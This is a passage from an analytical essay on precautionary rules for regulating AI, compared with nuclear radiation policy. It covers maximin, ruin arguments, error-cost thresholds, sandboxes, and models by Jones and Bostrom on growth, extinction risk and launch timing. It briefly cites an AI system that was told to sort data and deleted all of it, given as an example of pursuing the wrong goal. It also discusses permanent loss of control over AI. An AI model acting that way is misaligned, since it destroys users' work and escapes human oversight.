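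Economists make a more general objection, first raised against Rawls, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would always give up larger gains to raise the minimum. Sunstein answers that this assumes the chooser has probabilities, and under pure uncertainty there are none. He concedes that the objection has force when the uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin means ignoring that every figure in that range is small. Since he also thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, his concession covers most real decisions.

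Sunstein advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He supports maximin when the worst case under one option is far worse than under the other, the possible gains are similar and the precaution is not extremely costly. He argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he finds strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary, when the danger is a catastrophe with unknown odds and it would be imprudent to wait and learn.

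### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a stricter but narrower rule. It applies only to ruin, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as human extinction. They recommend ordinary risk management for everything else.

Their argument begins with repetition. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. With a fixed yearly chance of ruin *p*, the chance of being ruined within *n* years is:

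**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within a century | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Earlier gains do not help those who are later ruined. Suppose a gambler's fortune grows by 10% every year, but each year also carries a 1% risk of losing everything permanently. After a century, the average fortune is about 5,000 times the starting sum, so a cost-benefit analysis strongly favors the gamble even though 63% of such gamblers have nothing.

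Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That goes too far if the risk declines. Suppose the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year as people learn to control the technology. The total chance over all future time is then about 10%, which is still a terrible risk but not a certainty. This calculation assumes that the danger will fall, and whether it does depends on the technology.

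They decide which dangers need the strict rule by asking how far the harm can spread and how fat its tail is. Past data are a good guide to local harms with thin tails, which come from many small, independent events. Systemic harms with fat tails spread through connected parts of the world, and a single event can outweigh all the others. Their table has four quadrants. The examples below are not theirs, since they discuss nuclear energy but not AI.

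| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tail** | Safe: routine radiation doses, a biased hiring tool at one company | Safe, but calculate the risks: frequent minor errors in an AI model that millions of people use |
| **Fat tail** | Manage the risks rigorously: reactor accidents | Apply the precautionary principle: a permanent loss of control over advanced AI |

Taleb and his co-authors exclude small-scale nuclear energy from their principle because specialists have studied its risks extensively and the damage would not be global. They would want to reconsider if the world used nuclear energy in very large quantities. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry association had paid him for lectures on risk.) Low-dose radiation is an even clearer case for ordinary risk management than reactors are.

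Their reasoning also conflicts with the linear no-threshold model, in which the predicted number of cancers depends only on the total dose. They argue that one large shock harms fragile things more than many small shocks with the same total, as a big stone hurts a person more than pebbles of the same total weight. Anyone who applied this argument to radiation would worry less about small doses than regulators do.

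AI is harder to place than the table suggests. Everyday harms would move from the top row to the bottom if they interacted as Kasirzadeh fears. Taleb and colleagues think analysts can judge whether a risk is systemic by studying how a system is connected, without computing probabilities. AI systems are well connected, since people run copies of the same model all over the world. But connections show only that a harm could spread. A global messaging service also links billions of people, and that alone is no reason to expect it to cause extinction. Analysts still have to explain how the system could cause an irreversible disaster.

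Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops, their main example, in the bottom right quadrant and called for severe limits on them. Sunstein now considers that example, like nuclear power, badly out of date, which is a reason for caution about their approach. They could reply that a few decades without ruin are weak evidence of safety. That is true, but one could say the same about almost any new technology.

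### When tiny probabilities take over

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss because its effects last forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But this also removes the difference between large and small probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-trillion chance have the same infinite expected loss, so a regulator who reduced the first to the second would appear to gain nothing.

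The calculation also gives no answer when either choice could lead to ruin. A ban on advanced AI might prevent AI from causing human extinction, or it might leave humanity without a tool that could have stopped a lethal pandemic. If both are possible, the regulator has to compare two infinite expected harms. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new technology as a cure, because interventions have unforeseen side effects. This rule of thumb is sensible and favours not building the AI, but it does not follow from treating ruin as infinitely bad, because that applies equally to both choices.

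They accept that some risks are practically zero, such as the risk that scratching your nose will end life on Earth. That risk is negligible because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, but a new technology has no such record.

Giving extinction a finite value avoids the infinities, but the result still depends on probabilities that nobody can check, as it did with Bostrom's figures. A lobbyist could claim that the same rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion or by one in a trillion, and its estimated value would change a thousandfold.

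A regulator might therefore decide to ignore very small risks. Stefánsson showed that the two obvious ways to do this create problems for anyone who also accepts some trade-offs between catastrophe and ordinary benefits. He thinks nearly everyone accepts such trade-offs. For instance, people who know about the warnings still support AI research because they want fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. His proofs require only rankings of likelihood, but numbers make them easier to follow.

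One way is to ignore small differences. Suppose a regulator disregards any difference in the chance of catastrophe below one percentage point and can choose between three AI policies:

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0% | small |
| Moderate | 1.6% | medium |
| Loose | 2.2% | large |

The regulator prefers moderate to strict because the difference of 0.6 points does not count and the moderate policy has larger benefits. It prefers loose to moderate for the same reason. But the difference between strict and loose is 1.2 points, which does count, so it prefers strict to loose. These preferences are circular, so whichever policy the regulator adopts, it prefers another one.

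The other way is to accept any chance of catastrophe below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and ten companies each apply to release a model with a separate 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each application passes, but together the ten models carry a risk of about 2%, twice the threshold. To keep the total risk below the threshold, a regulator would have to consider every model that anyone will ever submit, all at once, which is impossible. The exact figure is also arbitrary, and it would allow a trivial product with a 0.99% risk but not a cure for cancer with a 1.01% risk.

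The circular preferences are the more damaging result because they leave the regulator with no stable choice. Regulators can work with a threshold, as nuclear regulators already do. They have faced the problem Stefánsson describes, because a limit for each reactor does not limit the risk from the whole fleet. An AI regulator could limit the total risk from all models and give each applicant a share. It would have to forecast the number of applicants and find some way to measure their risks, but this approach would not be irrational.

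Defenders of precaution can also say that the proofs do not apply where nobody can even rank the likelihoods. Stefánsson accepts this, though he believes that people are almost never so ignorant. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) partly answers this defence by proving a similar conflict for cases in which some likelihoods cannot be compared and some values cannot be ranked against each other. The conflict arises if a substantially higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable in even one pair of options, so anyone who agrees that such a pair exists cannot also hold that a substantially higher chance of catastrophe always rules an option out.

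### The case for applying worst-case rules to AI

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson recommends maximin for AI. He was responding to *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, which had argued that governments should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this standard would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities, and he sees no reason for them to wait for such probabilities before acting on AI.

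He also argues that experts are not guessing blindly, because they can break the danger into steps and look for precedents. Machines already do better than people at some games and tests, which is a precedent for the arrival of AI more capable than people. A system that was told to sort data quickly deleted it all, which shows how AI could pursue the wrong goal. The extinctions that humans have caused show what a more capable species may do to a weaker one. Experts can then multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate the overall risk.

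The method is reasonable, but it gives a very wide range. If each of the three steps has a probability of 20%, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8%. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.03% to 22%.

This is a problem for Tokson. If experts can estimate the risk, even within a wide range, the uncertainty is bounded and the usual argument for maximin weakens. If they cannot, the survey he cites, in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, is weak evidence. He seems to want regulators to take the estimates seriously without treating them as exact, which is sensible but is not maximin.

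Maximin does not justify the measure he supports either. He praised California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it 13 days later. The bill might have made a catastrophe less likely, but it could not have ruled one out. The worst possible outcome was therefore the same with or without it, so strict maximin gave no reason to prefer either. Strict maximin favours only measures that make the disaster impossible, such as a complete and effective ban.

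Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this obligation on precaution, which they treat as a general principle of international law, together with governments' duty to protect the right to life.

Druzin and colleagues start their case with the Rio Declaration, which says that uncertainty "shall not" be a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. Courts later went further. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea tied precaution to governments' duty of due diligence, and applied it wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle in 2009, when it ruled that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial dangers properly.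 Treaties have extended precaution from the environment to chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues argue that the warnings from AI researchers meet the same standard. They quote a diplomat from Vanuatu, who said of rising seas in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," and argue that waiting for proof about AI could also be fatal.

The argument is weakest where it extends precaution to AI. The Rio text concerns environmental degradation and calls only for cost-effective measures. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. Druzin and colleagues report this and other doubts, and acknowledge that it is unclear what the duty requires.

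Even if they are right that the duty exists, it may not require much. In a dispute over the MOX plant, a British factory for nuclear fuel, the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two sides to cooperate and exchange information about the risks. It did not order either side to accept the other's view of the danger. A comparable duty for AI would oblige governments to investigate the danger, tell one another what they find and take appropriate precautions. That is far weaker than a rule of avoiding the worst case whatever the burden, and easier to defend, because those steps demand little compared with the harm they might prevent.

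### The version that survives

Maximin fails as a general rule because it ignores the size of the benefits and any reduction in risk that doesn't eliminate it. Assigning an infinite cost to catastrophe fails too, because any nonzero probability then gives the same infinite expected cost. The remaining option is a rule that uses whatever people know about the probabilities and is cautious only about what they don't know.

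Stewart describes such a rule, which draws on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The regulator starts with a range of credible probabilities instead of a single figure, and keeps only the options that are best on average under at least one probability in that range. From these, the regulator chooses the option with the best average result under its least favourable probability.

Here is an invented example with three policies for a powerful AI system. The controls prevent four out of five catastrophes, so if the system is dangerous, they cut the average loss from 1,000 to 200.

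| Policy | If safe | If dangerous, on average | Average at a 0.1% chance of danger | Average at 2% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 10 | −1,000 | 9.0 | −10.2 | −91 |
| Release with controls | 8 | −200 | 7.8 | 3.8 | −12.8 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict maximin the regulator would ban the system, since a catastrophe remains possible even with controls. Under Stewart's rule the choice depends on the range of credible estimates. If they run from 0.1% to 2%, a ban is never the best policy, so the regulator excludes it. Free release is best at the low end and controls at the high end. At their least favourable estimates, free release averages −10.2 and controls average 3.8, so the regulator chooses controls. If credible estimates reach 10%, a ban is best at that end of the range, and the regulator chooses it.

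A ban becomes the better choice when the highest estimate that the regulator accepts as credible reaches about 3.8%. To meet Gardiner's demand for realism, the regulator should count an estimate only if it comes with written reasons of the kind that Phillips-Robins proposes. Otherwise, whoever gave the highest estimate would set policy. The size of the benefits matters just as much. If they were ten times as large, a ban would become the better choice only at about 29%.

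Some defenders of precaution would reverse the two steps, avoiding catastrophe before weighing benefits. Stewart's order is more persuasive for regulators, because it stops them from adopting a precaution that no credible estimate supports. It also requires no separate rule about which dangers are catastrophic.

The same rule gives a sensible answer for low-dose radiation. Credible slopes run from zero to about 15% per sievert, the upper end of the rough conversion from INWORKS. At that upper slope and a value of life of $9 million, avoiding a person-rem is worth $13,500. No credible estimate justifies shielding that costs $20,000 per person-rem, so a regulator would reject it at the first step. A measure that costs $4,000 per person-rem would pass both steps, even though the true benefit might be zero. The rule allows more spending than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's $5,200 per person-rem,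 but it still sets a limit because the evidence limits how harmful a small dose can be.

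## The costs of too much caution and of too little

A regulator who has to decide before the evidence is complete can mistakenly restrict something safe or permit something harmful. A simple model of these two errors applies to both radiation and AI, and it shows why the same attitude to caution can lead to different decisions about each.

### The error-cost threshold

Let *R* be the cost of a mistaken restriction, *P* the cost of a mistaken permission and *p* the probability that the technology is harmful. Restricting costs (1 − *p*) × *R* on average, and permitting costs *p* × *P*. Restriction is therefore the better choice when:

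***p* > *R* / (*R* + *P*)**

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken permission is 99 times as bad as a mistaken restriction, the threshold is 1%.

A restriction usually costs something even when it proves necessary, so *P* is the harm it would have prevented minus its cost. If that cost is the same whether or not the danger is real, the threshold is the cost divided by the harm the restriction would prevent. A restriction that costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm is worth imposing if the chance that the danger is real is above 5%. If it would prevent only half of that harm, the threshold doubles to 10%.

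### Red, amber and green

A regulator can use the threshold to decide what to do based on today's knowledge, but another study might change the answer. Kaivanto accounts for this possibility using signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy evidence.

In his model, a study gives each technology a risk score. The scores of safe technologies follow a bell curve, and those of harmful ones follow a second bell curve with the same spread but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′. It represents how well the science separates safe cases from harmful ones. The regulator restricts anything that scores above a cut-off, and the best cut-off depends on the ratio of the expected costs of the two errors:

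**cost ratio = (1 − *p*)*R* / (*p* × *P*)**

**best cut-off = *d*′/2 + ln(cost ratio) / *d*′**

At a ratio of 1, the cut-off lies midway between the two averages. As mistaken permission becomes worse relative to mistaken restriction, the ratio falls, which lowers the cut-off. Eventually nearly every possible score lies above it, and the regulator would restrict the technology whatever the study found. Kaivanto calls this the red zone. In the green zone, the regulator would permit the technology whatever the study found. In the amber zone between them, the result could change the decision, so he recommends waiting and monitoring.

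The boundaries depend on what chance of surprise the regulator is willing to ignore. If it is 1%, the red zone covers cases in which even a safe technology would have less than a 1% chance of scoring low enough to be allowed. The green zone covers cases in which even a harmful technology would have less than a 1% chance of scoring high enough to be restricted.

| *d*′ | Chance that a harmful case outscores a safe one | Red if the cost ratio is below | Green if the cost ratio is above |
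|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.06 | 17 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.001 | 770 |

Poor science narrows the amber zone, because there is little point in waiting for a study that will reveal almost nothing. When *d*′ is 0, the zone disappears and the regulator returns to the simple threshold. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who distrust scientists act as if *d*′ were 0, so a small disagreement about costs can lead one group to demand a ban and another to demand no rules.

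### Why trials belong in the amber zone

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, often with temporary exemptions from some rules. Financial regulators popularised the idea, and Kaivanto counts 142 sandboxes open worldwide. In 2024 the British medicines regulator started AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices.

Sandboxes suit the amber zone because they produce evidence that could settle the decision. The regulator learns how the product behaves, which raises *d*′, and can better estimate how bad each error would be. Kaivanto adds that limiting a trial's size and duration keeps the cost ratio from becoming extreme.

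A small trial does not always move a release from the red zone to the amber zone. Suppose a full release has an *R* of 10, a *P* of 1,000 and a 10% chance of being harmful, which gives a cost ratio of 0.09. With a *d*′ of 0.5, it is in the red zone. If a trial with 1% of the users divides both *R* and *P* by 100, the ratio is still 0.09. The trial reaches the amber zone only if the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, perhaps because the worst damage requires mass use, or if the trial is informative enough, since a ratio of 0.09 is amber with a *d*′ of 1.

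Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular applications of general-purpose AI but not for the underlying models. A regulator can list the ways a diagnostic tool might fail. A general-purpose model has an open-ended set of uses, and its users include careless people and criminals. People can also run some models on their own computers in any country. Nobody can list all the possible errors, let alone estimate how much harm they would do, so Kaivanto concludes that a sandbox for such models would need a different justification from his.

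This objection is strong against a trial that is supposed to certify a general-purpose model as safe overall. It is weaker against a narrower trial, such as one that tests whether the model gives useful help with making a particular kind of weapon. A regulator can estimate the consequences of error for that one danger without knowing all the model's other uses.

Even ordinary sandboxes have been slow to start. The EU's AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have one running. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reported that the European Commission was still working out common rules for them.

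### A small dose reduction and an AI safeguard

The inputs in the next two examples are illustrative. In the first, a nuclear plant could spend $100,000 on shielding that avoids 50 person-rem. If LNT is right, avoiding that dose is worth $260,000 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's price, so *R* is $100,000 and *P* is $160,000. The example assumes a 70% chance that LNT is right and a 30% chance that such doses are harmless. Studies can hardly detect effects this small, so *d*′ is 0.2.

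| Change to the radiation example | Threshold | Cost ratio | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.27 | Red: require the shielding |
| Shielding costs $200,000 | 77% | 1.4 | Amber |
| Shielding costs $1 million | above 100% | – | Green: do without it |
| Only a 20% chance that LNT is right | 38% | 2.5 | Green |
| Each person-rem is worth $13,500 | 15% | 0.07 | Red |

Whether the shielding is worth buying depends mostly on its price. At $1 million it isn't worth buying even if LNT is certainly right, and it still isn't if averting a person-rem is worth $13,500, the value implied by the upper end of the INWORKS estimates. The probability that LNT is right matters only for measures cheap enough to be worth buying if LNT were certain.

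In the second example, a safeguard for the most advanced AI models costs $10 billion. If the models are dangerous, they will cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people unless the safeguard prevents it, which it has a 10% chance of doing. At $9 million per life, the catastrophe would cost $90 trillion, so the safeguard would prevent an expected $9 trillion of harm if the models are dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are, and *d*′ is 0.5.

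| Change to the AI example | Threshold | Cost ratio | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 0.11 | Red: require the safeguard |
| Safeguard costs $100 billion | 1.1% | 1.1 | Amber |
| Chance of danger is 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 11 | Green: do without it |
| Safeguard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working | 11% | 12 | Green |
| Catastrophe kills eight billion people | 0.00014% | 0.0001 | Red |
| Better tests (*d*′ = 1) | 0.11% | 0.11 | Amber |

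Here the result depends on the chance of danger, the size of the catastrophe and how likely the safeguard is to work. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and nobody has data to rule this out. People often argue about the first two and assume the safeguard works, but one that hardly ever works is a poor choice even against a frightening risk.

### The innovation principle

Advocates of faster AI development complain that regulators neglect *R*. Since 2013, a European industry group has promoted an "innovation principle" alongside the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, officials should fully assess how a rule would affect innovation. Some critics see it as a lobbying device, but Kaivanto points out that it is compatible with weak precaution, since under both, regulators should account for the losses from error. In the threshold formula, applying the weak principle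 means estimating *R* honestly.

Castro and McLaughlin defended a stronger version in their 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They want policymakers to replace precaution with the innovation principle and argue, as quoted by Kaivanto, that "speculative concerns" should not hold back "concrete benefits". They draw on the writer Adam Thierer, who would allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and would deal with any problems later.

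Kaivanto calls this the mirror image of the strictest form of precaution, because it leaves no room for trade-offs. Thierer's approach is reasonable when people can easily reverse a mistaken permission, since *P* is then small. But in the AI example above, the safeguard is worth adopting at a risk of 1%, which many people would call speculative. That word describes the quality of the evidence for *p* and gives no information about *P*.

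### Growth against extinction

A serious estimate of *R* has to include AI's possible benefits to people. The economist Charles Jones compared those benefits with the risk of extinction in a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*. In a simple version of his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to keep using it.

The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption once they are rich. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, society uses AI for 40 years and incomes rise about 50-fold. The chance of extinction over that period is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three. This result surprised Jones, according to his business school, Stanford GSB.

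If extra consumption loses value faster, as it does with the function −1/*C* from the debate over Weitzman's theorem, wellbeing has a ceiling. According to Markus Academy (2023), a summary of a talk by Jones, the largest acceptable one-off risk is one minus the ratio of wellbeing without AI to wellbeing with it. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. On a scale where life today scores 6, life with infinite wealth then scores 7. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow, the largest acceptable risk would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. It would be lower if incomes were going to grow without AI.

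For AI that raises growth to 10%, Jones puts the acceptable risk at 33% with logarithmic utility and at 2% or less with utility functions of the second kind. If AI also halved death rates, the second figure would rise to about 25%. Longer lives make such a difference because extra years of life remain valuable when extra consumption adds little. Most of *R* may therefore come from medical advances rather than economic growth, and economic models are little help in predicting whether AI would halve death rates.

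In Jones's original model, society chooses between AI with its risk and slow growth without it. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for more growth without AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks, because they make the alternative to immediate deployment more attractive.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

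Nick Bostrom estimated a far larger *R*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model has four assumptions:

- People alive today have 40 years left on average.
- A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years.
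- An unsuccessful one would kill everybody at once.
- Only people who are already alive count.

Never building a superintelligence that would have worked costs each person 1,360 years, and building one that fails costs 40. These are *R* and *P*, and the threshold is:

**1,360 / (1,360 + 40) = 97.1%**

On these assumptions, building superintelligence would raise life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, *R* would be 20 and the threshold would fall to 33.3%.

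A choice between now and never ignores the possibility of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model has a formula for the best delay:

**delay = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]**

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. The results below are from Bostrom and do not discount the future.

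| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

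Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait while safety barely improves. Discounting generally favours more patience, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a launch might bring. If the initial risk is 50% and there is no safety progress, a discount rate of 3% a year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching.

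The short delays also depend on a questionable death rate. To give everyone 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying every year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. People who are unlikely to die soon lose less by waiting. With a death rate of 0.8%, an initial risk of 20% and a 10% yearly fall in risk, his formula gives a delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. The right delay is probably somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

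Bostrom also considers when a pause would help most. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow as they run out of easy improvements. In most of his scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause at that stage lasts between about four months and a little over a year. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that safety tests are worthwhile whether they shorten or lengthen the wait, provided that whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

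Launching AI sooner would benefit some people more than others. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier date. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

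The most important assumption may be that only existing people count. Governments seldom give much weight to people in the distant future, so this assumption fairly describes ordinary politics. But if the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's earlier estimate also count, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh the deaths caused by waiting. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who counts future generations could justify very long delays if they made extinction less likely. He does not withdraw that argument in the 2026 paper, but leaves future generations for later work.

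### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, a government can still consider how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

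His main example uses these inputs:

- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which would come in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An American life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with different inputs, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small and the spending ineffective.

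The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones uses. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs $134,000 per person. At $10 million per life, reducing a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth $33,000. The discrepancy arises because his equation subtracts one year of lost consumption but counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending.

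If the equation counted the cost of all ten years and kept the other inputs, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. Spending would become worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, which was the median answer to one version of the question in a survey of AI researchers, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

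This correction does not show that safety spending is wasteful, because the result depends on Jones's assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the total risk. If each dollar bought ten times as much safety, the corrected equation would justify spending 2% of GDP a year even at a 1% risk. The case for a large budget therefore depends on finding measures that work, which a government could start doing with a small budget.

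### If AI could prevent other catastrophes

AI might also reduce dangers from other sources. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war and defend people against engineered diseases. He thinks the risk from other new technologies is likely to grow without it. If he is right, a mistaken restriction on AI could itself lead to extinction, and *R* would include some of the same losses as *P*.

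Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe AI would halve it. Each year of delay then adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction. For someone who counts only people alive today, this added risk amounts to four million expected deaths, far fewer than the 62 million people who already die each year. For someone who counts future generations, it may be the most important harm from waiting. A year's pause would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.05 percentage points.

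Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger from launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the danger from AI by no more than that year adds in other dangers. He found that a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls any such estimate very speculative.

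The argument requires evidence that AI would reduce other dangers faster than it creates new ones. Bostrom expects that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for example by helping people make biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. But it is also a reason to restrict their dangerous uses, which a government could do without delaying medical research.

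### Cheap safeguards and long pauses

Much of the argument about *R* concerns what would be lost by stopping AI, but most proposed rules would not stop it. In Kaivanto's model, *R* and *P* apply to a particular intervention rather than to a technology, so a regulator has to estimate them separately for a security standard, a month of testing and a five-year pause.

The next example counts as much harm from waiting as Bostrom does, by assuming that a successful superintelligence would prevent every death. A month's delay for testing would then allow about 5 million deaths, and a five-year pause would allow 310 million. Suppose the month of testing removes a tenth of the risk of extinction and the pause removes half.

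| | One month of testing | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 1% | 8 million | 40 million |
| Lives lost through delay | 5 million | 310 million |
| Risk above which it is worthwhile | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| The same threshold if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 0.06% | 0.8% |

If the risk is 1%, the testing is worthwhile but the pause is not. If the risk is 10%, both are worthwhile. Both are also worthwhile at 1% if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different medical benefits from AI, yet still agree on the testing. Counting future generations would lower all four thresholds, unless the delay left humanity exposed to other dangers for longer.

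The amount of risk removed matters as much as the length of the delay, because a month of testing removes no risk if the company ignores the results.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Hardware could keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These possibilities raise *R* or reduce the harm a pause prevents. However, Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and some depend on how governments design the pause.

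He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its head start for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the pause would be short, since he estimates the current lead at a few months at most. A longer pause would need governments to act, and a worldwide one would need an agreement that they could enforce. The leading countries could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. This would sacrifice less than an open-ended ban, and the countries could extend it if the tests went badly.

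## How well the evidence on AI fits the argument

A pause, or even a month of extra testing, is justified only if the danger it addresses is real. The case for extra caution about AI therefore rests on four factual claims: a catastrophe is a credible possibility, nobody could undo it, warnings may come too late, and the proposed safeguards would make it less likely. Researchers have produced many estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but far less evidence on whether safeguards would prevent one.

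### What experts estimate

The most familiar figure dates from 2023, when the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which set no deadline, was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

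In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods that work well for geopolitical events, tried to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

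A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers smaller disasters that could happen sooner. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and reasons over several rounds, read one another's and can revise their own. They estimated the chance that each kind of risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, both if organisations and governments added no new safeguards and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

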